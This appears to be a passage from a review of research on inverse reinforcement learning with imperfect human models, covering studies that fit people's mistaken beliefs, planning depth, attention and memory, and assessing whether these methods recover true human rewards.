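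### The Lunar Lander study

Reddy and colleagues asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, which gave nine tasks with known rewards. Each person played 45 episodes without help and 45 with it, in an order that varied between participants.

The game's physics depends on seven settings, including engine power and game speed. The program searched for settings under which the participants' failed landings would have been closer to optimal, and game speed mattered most. The best fit was a slower game than the real one, with weaker forces. This is consistent with the participants' play, since they seemed to underestimate gravity and often crashed.

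The program then used the fitted physics to help players. When a player pressed a key, it calculated where the spacecraft would have gone in the slower game and chose the action that would come closest to that result in the real game. With this help, participants landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

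The design also bears on whether one model can fit several people. According to the appendix of *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, each participant received help from a model trained on the unassisted play of all earlier participants. A model trained afterwards on the participant's own play was the same. At least in this game, people erred in the same direction, so pooling their data did not hide the bias. The ten players that Hong and colleagues recorded also misjudged gravity.

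The study does not test reward inference, because the helper works from the player's expected next position and never estimates a reward. It also does not prove that the players held false beliefs, because someone who understands gravity but reacts late might also look like a good player of a slower game. The help reduced the average speed by 30%, which may have made the game easier whatever the player believed, and the study compared it only with no help.

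### Inferring rewards and beliefs together from ratings

Gong and Zhang infer rewards and mistaken beliefs jointly from people's ratings of a robot's behaviour. They assume that a person gives a high rating when the robot does what the person thinks is best, given their beliefs about what the robot can do. The program fits two probability distributions to the ratings, one over the rewards and one over the believed transitions.

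In their user study, a robot fetches coffee, sometimes in the rain. It can take an umbrella, but may then spill the coffee. One group of participants saw a humanoid robot and another saw a wheeled one. Before any demonstration, the researchers asked participants how likely the robot was to spill coffee while holding an umbrella and how much they cared about the robot getting wet. They recruited 20 people for each robot online and kept 12 valid responses for each.

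On a five-point scale, participants rated the humanoid more likely to spill (3.58 against 2.92), although the researchers had made it less likely to spill. They also cared more about keeping it dry (3.67 against 2.83). The program correctly inferred this preference from ratings of seven demonstrations. When Gong and Zhang ran the same program with the beliefs fixed at their true values, it inferred the opposite.

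This compares an assumed model with a partly learned one on data from real people, with an independent check on what those people wanted. The check is weak because it consists of one survey question, and the program only had to reproduce which of two small groups scored higher, which would happen by chance half the time.

### How far ahead people look

The beliefs in these models stay the same throughout a task, but a person's planning depth may change. Someone crossing a road might think only about the next car at one moment and plan the whole crossing at another. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) fits a planning depth that changes with the state.

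Their method extends adversarial IRL (AIRL). In AIRL, a classifier learns to tell a person's actions from those of a policy, and its output also supplies the reward on which the policy trains. As the two take turns, the policy becomes harder to distinguish from the person. State-Conditional AIRL (SC-AIRL) trains several policies on one shared reward. The policy for depth h learns from the explicit sum of the next h rewards, and a separate network estimates the value of everything after that. A further network, the router, looks at the current state s and gives each depth a probability p(h | s). The combined policy is

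π(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) πʰ(a | s), summed over the depths h.

Depth therefore means something different here than it did for the myopic demonstrator in the corridor, who ignored any reward beyond the fourth iteration. A policy of depth 5 still takes later rewards into account through the estimate. Kim, Jeong and colleagues note that if the estimate were exact, the average training signal would be the same at every depth. The policies differ because the estimates are imperfect, so the depth assigned to a person is at best an indirect measure of how far they look ahead.

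The researchers fitted the model separately to each participant in two games. In the first, 52 people had 30 seconds to cross a series of roads on foot, with a penalty for being hit that depended on the car's colour. In the second, 47 people overtook traffic on a three-lane highway; these data came from a 2024 publication by Lee, Song and colleagues. The researchers withheld some maps and traffic scenarios from the fitting and measured how often each model's most probable action matched the participant's.

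| Model | Pedestrian crossing | Highway overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One fixed depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Several depths, with a mixture fixed for each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| SC-AIRL | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Plain imitation, without a reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |

SC-AIRL predicted people better than standard AIRL, which assumes that people plan without a limit. On the crossing task, a single limited depth accounts for 6 of the 10 points gained. On the highway, about half of the gain comes from letting the mixture change with the state.

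Plain imitation, which learns to map states straight to actions, was more accurate than SC-AIRL on both tasks. On the highway task, participants left the controls alone in 79.4% of the withheld states, so a model that always predicted "do nothing" would match plain imitation and beat SC-AIRL. But this accuracy measure ignores how much probability a model gives to the other actions. On a measure that accounts for this, SC-AIRL did far better than standard AIRL on both tasks.

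Some of the advantage over AIRL may come from the router's training rather than from depth. The router trains directly on the participant's actions, much as plain imitation does, so it could improve predictions by choosing among any set of varied policies. Testing a router that chooses among policies of the same depth would help separate the two effects.

### Fitting the depths after the reward

The standard version of SC-AIRL trains the reward and the policies without the router, giving all depths equal weight. It then trains the router with everything else frozen. Kim, Jeong and colleagues compared this with training the router alongside the rest. On the crossing task, the separately trained model predicted 76.8% of actions correctly, and the jointly trained model predicted 72.6%. With a different form of router, the figures were 76.7% and 71.9%.

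They suggest that a router that keeps changing also changes the mixture against which the classifier trains, so each policy's training target keeps shifting. Fitting in stages also worked better in Reddy and colleagues' simulation, but Shah and colleagues had found little difference between joint and alternating training when the planner started out optimal. The SC-AIRL comparison used the same episodes for training and testing, and the researchers did not retune the joint version. It also measured predicted actions, so it cannot show which version learned the better reward.

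### What the reward comparison shows

Kim, Jeong and colleagues correlated the rewards that SC-AIRL and standard AIRL learned for each participant. The average correlation was 0.75 on the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway task. When they trained the same method twice from different random starts, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.85 on the crossing task and 0.83 to 0.88 on the highway task. Changing the planner therefore altered the reward slightly more than retraining did on the crossing task, and no more than retraining did on the highway task.

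Recovering rewards similar to standard AIRL's is odd evidence for a method meant to correct standard AIRL's planner. If the wrong planner distorts the reward, a better method should recover a different one. Similar rewards mean that either planning depth made little difference to the reward or both methods share the same error.

The corridor shows how the second can happen. When the four-iteration demonstrator steps left from cell 3, an observer who assumes unlimited planning infers that the far reward is below 1.23, and one who assumes six iterations infers that it is below 2.24. The true value is 3. If each observer uses their upper bound as the estimate, their reward maps have a correlation of 0.95, but both estimates are too low.

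In a second, more informative comparison, Kim, Jeong and colleagues divided the crossing task into ten kinds of situation and checked whether the reward favoured moving forward or waiting in each. It favoured moving forward in all ten, although participants waited more often than they moved forward in six. So the reward is not just a record of what people did, whereas it would be under Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner. It could still be wrong in other ways, and the researchers say they do not treat it as an identifiable true reward.

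The crossing rates show why close imitation is not the same as a good reward. Participants crossed successfully in 52% of the withheld episodes, compared with about 60% of attempts for the SC-AIRL policies and about 79% for the standard AIRL policies. SC-AIRL imitated the participants more closely, but a helper that acted like the standard AIRL policy would be more useful to someone who wanted to cross. Even the 79% rate is weak evidence about the learned reward, because training also gave every policy a fixed bonus for crossing and a penalty for being hit.

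Kim, Jeong and colleagues compared the inferred depths with questionnaire responses. Inferred depth varied less in more anxious participants, with a correlation of −0.30, but this fell to −0.23 and lost statistical significance when game scores were controlled for. In more impulsive participants, inferred depth changed more when a car was near. This correlation was significant on the highway task, at 0.42 with scores controlled for, but not on the crossing task. The change in depth on the highway also reproduced poorly across training runs.

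### What people notice and remember

A person can also plan well with correct beliefs and still go wrong by overlooking something. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who plans as if only some of the objects on the road existed. Before setting off, the driver picks a set C of objects to attend to, with probability

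P(C) ∝ exp( V(C) − |C| + H(C) ).

V(C) is the reward the driver can expect in the real world when planning with only the objects in C, and |C|, the number of those objects, represents the mental effort. The bias H(C) adds a weight λ for each object of a given type, such as ice or traffic cones. The program fits these weights and treats the reward as known.

Suppose that noticing an ice patch improves the expected total by 5. After subtracting 1 for effort, an unbiased driver notices it with a probability of 98%. With λ = −10 for ice, the probability falls to 0.2%, so the bias is easy to see in the driver's behaviour. But if overlooking a parked car would lower the expected total by 100, the driver notices it almost every time whether λ is −10 or −50, so the program cannot infer which weight is correct. Banerjee and colleagues found this pattern with 1,000 simulated drivers in a small grid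 world. The program recovered the weights for ice and cones well and the weight for parked cars less well.

They also looked for a reward function that could substitute for the missing attention. In one scenario, they gave an IRL program the true rewards and let it add a bonus or penalty for driving on ice, include random errors, and change the discount factor. The best-fitting model was noisier than the simulated driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also drove mostly over the first of two ice patches, while the simulated driver crossed both about equally often.

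In a more realistic simulator, the same approach recovered the attention weights of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each. The road scenes and the other cars' movements came from real recordings.

Memory errors depend on the person's history, which Shah and colleagues' planner leaves out. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a person who acts almost optimally on a faulty memory. The simulated agent has to look at an object in one room, remember it, and walk to the matching end of a T-shaped maze. At each step, every memory of the object disappears with probability θ.

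With θ = 0.4, the memory of a single look has a 22% chance of surviving three steps. If the agent looks on three steps in a row, the chance that at least one memory remains three steps after the last look is 37%, and the simulated agent does linger to look again. With θ = 0.7 it sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check, and with θ = 1 it guesses without looking. A planner without a memory parameter could only fit the return trip as noise or as a preference for the room.

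The program infers θ as the agent acts. It keeps a set of candidate values and simulates what an agent with each value would remember. After 45 steps, its average error had fallen by 90%. Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant on these estimates. The assistant did not intervene with agents that had good memories, reminded moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful ones where to go. The program was given the reward, the maze and the form of the memory loss, and its candidates included the true value of θ.

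### Whether any of them recovers a known human reward

| Work | Assumed | Fitted | Reward | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Near-optimal planning for the believed world | Believed transitions | Given while fitting beliefs, then inferred in simulation | 12 players, who tested the help but not the inferred rewards |
| Gong and Zhang | Ratings reflect the best behaviour for the believed world | Believed transitions | Inferred together with beliefs | 24 raters, checked against a survey question |
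| Kim, Jeong and colleagues | One reward shared by all depths | Policies for each depth and a router | Inferred, apart from fixed rewards at the end of an episode | 99 players, checked by predicting actions |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Optimal planning for the objects noticed | Three attention weights | Given | None |
| Zhu and colleagues | Near-optimal planning from faulty memory | One rate of forgetting | Given | None |

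None of these projects shows that a partly learned planner recovers a known human reward better than an assumed planner does. Gong and Zhang come closest, but they checked only the order of two group averages.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* reports one encouraging result from outside this group. A more realistic model of Lunar Lander players helped recover a known reward, the position of the landing pad. But the realistic part of that model was a policy learned by imitation, and it contained no partly specified planner.

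Reddy and colleagues' set-up would allow a direct test. Someone could fit a player's beliefs on eight of the nine landing sites, hide the ninth, and try to infer it from the player's failed landings, once with the fitted physics and once with the real physics. The crossing task allows a similar test. Participants earned a bonus that depended on their score, so the researchers could compare each learned reward with the scoring rules. Neither test would be perfect, because a player who has been told where to land may care more about avoiding a crash, and someone who hates being hit by a car, even in a game, may reasonably wait longer than the scoring rules justify.
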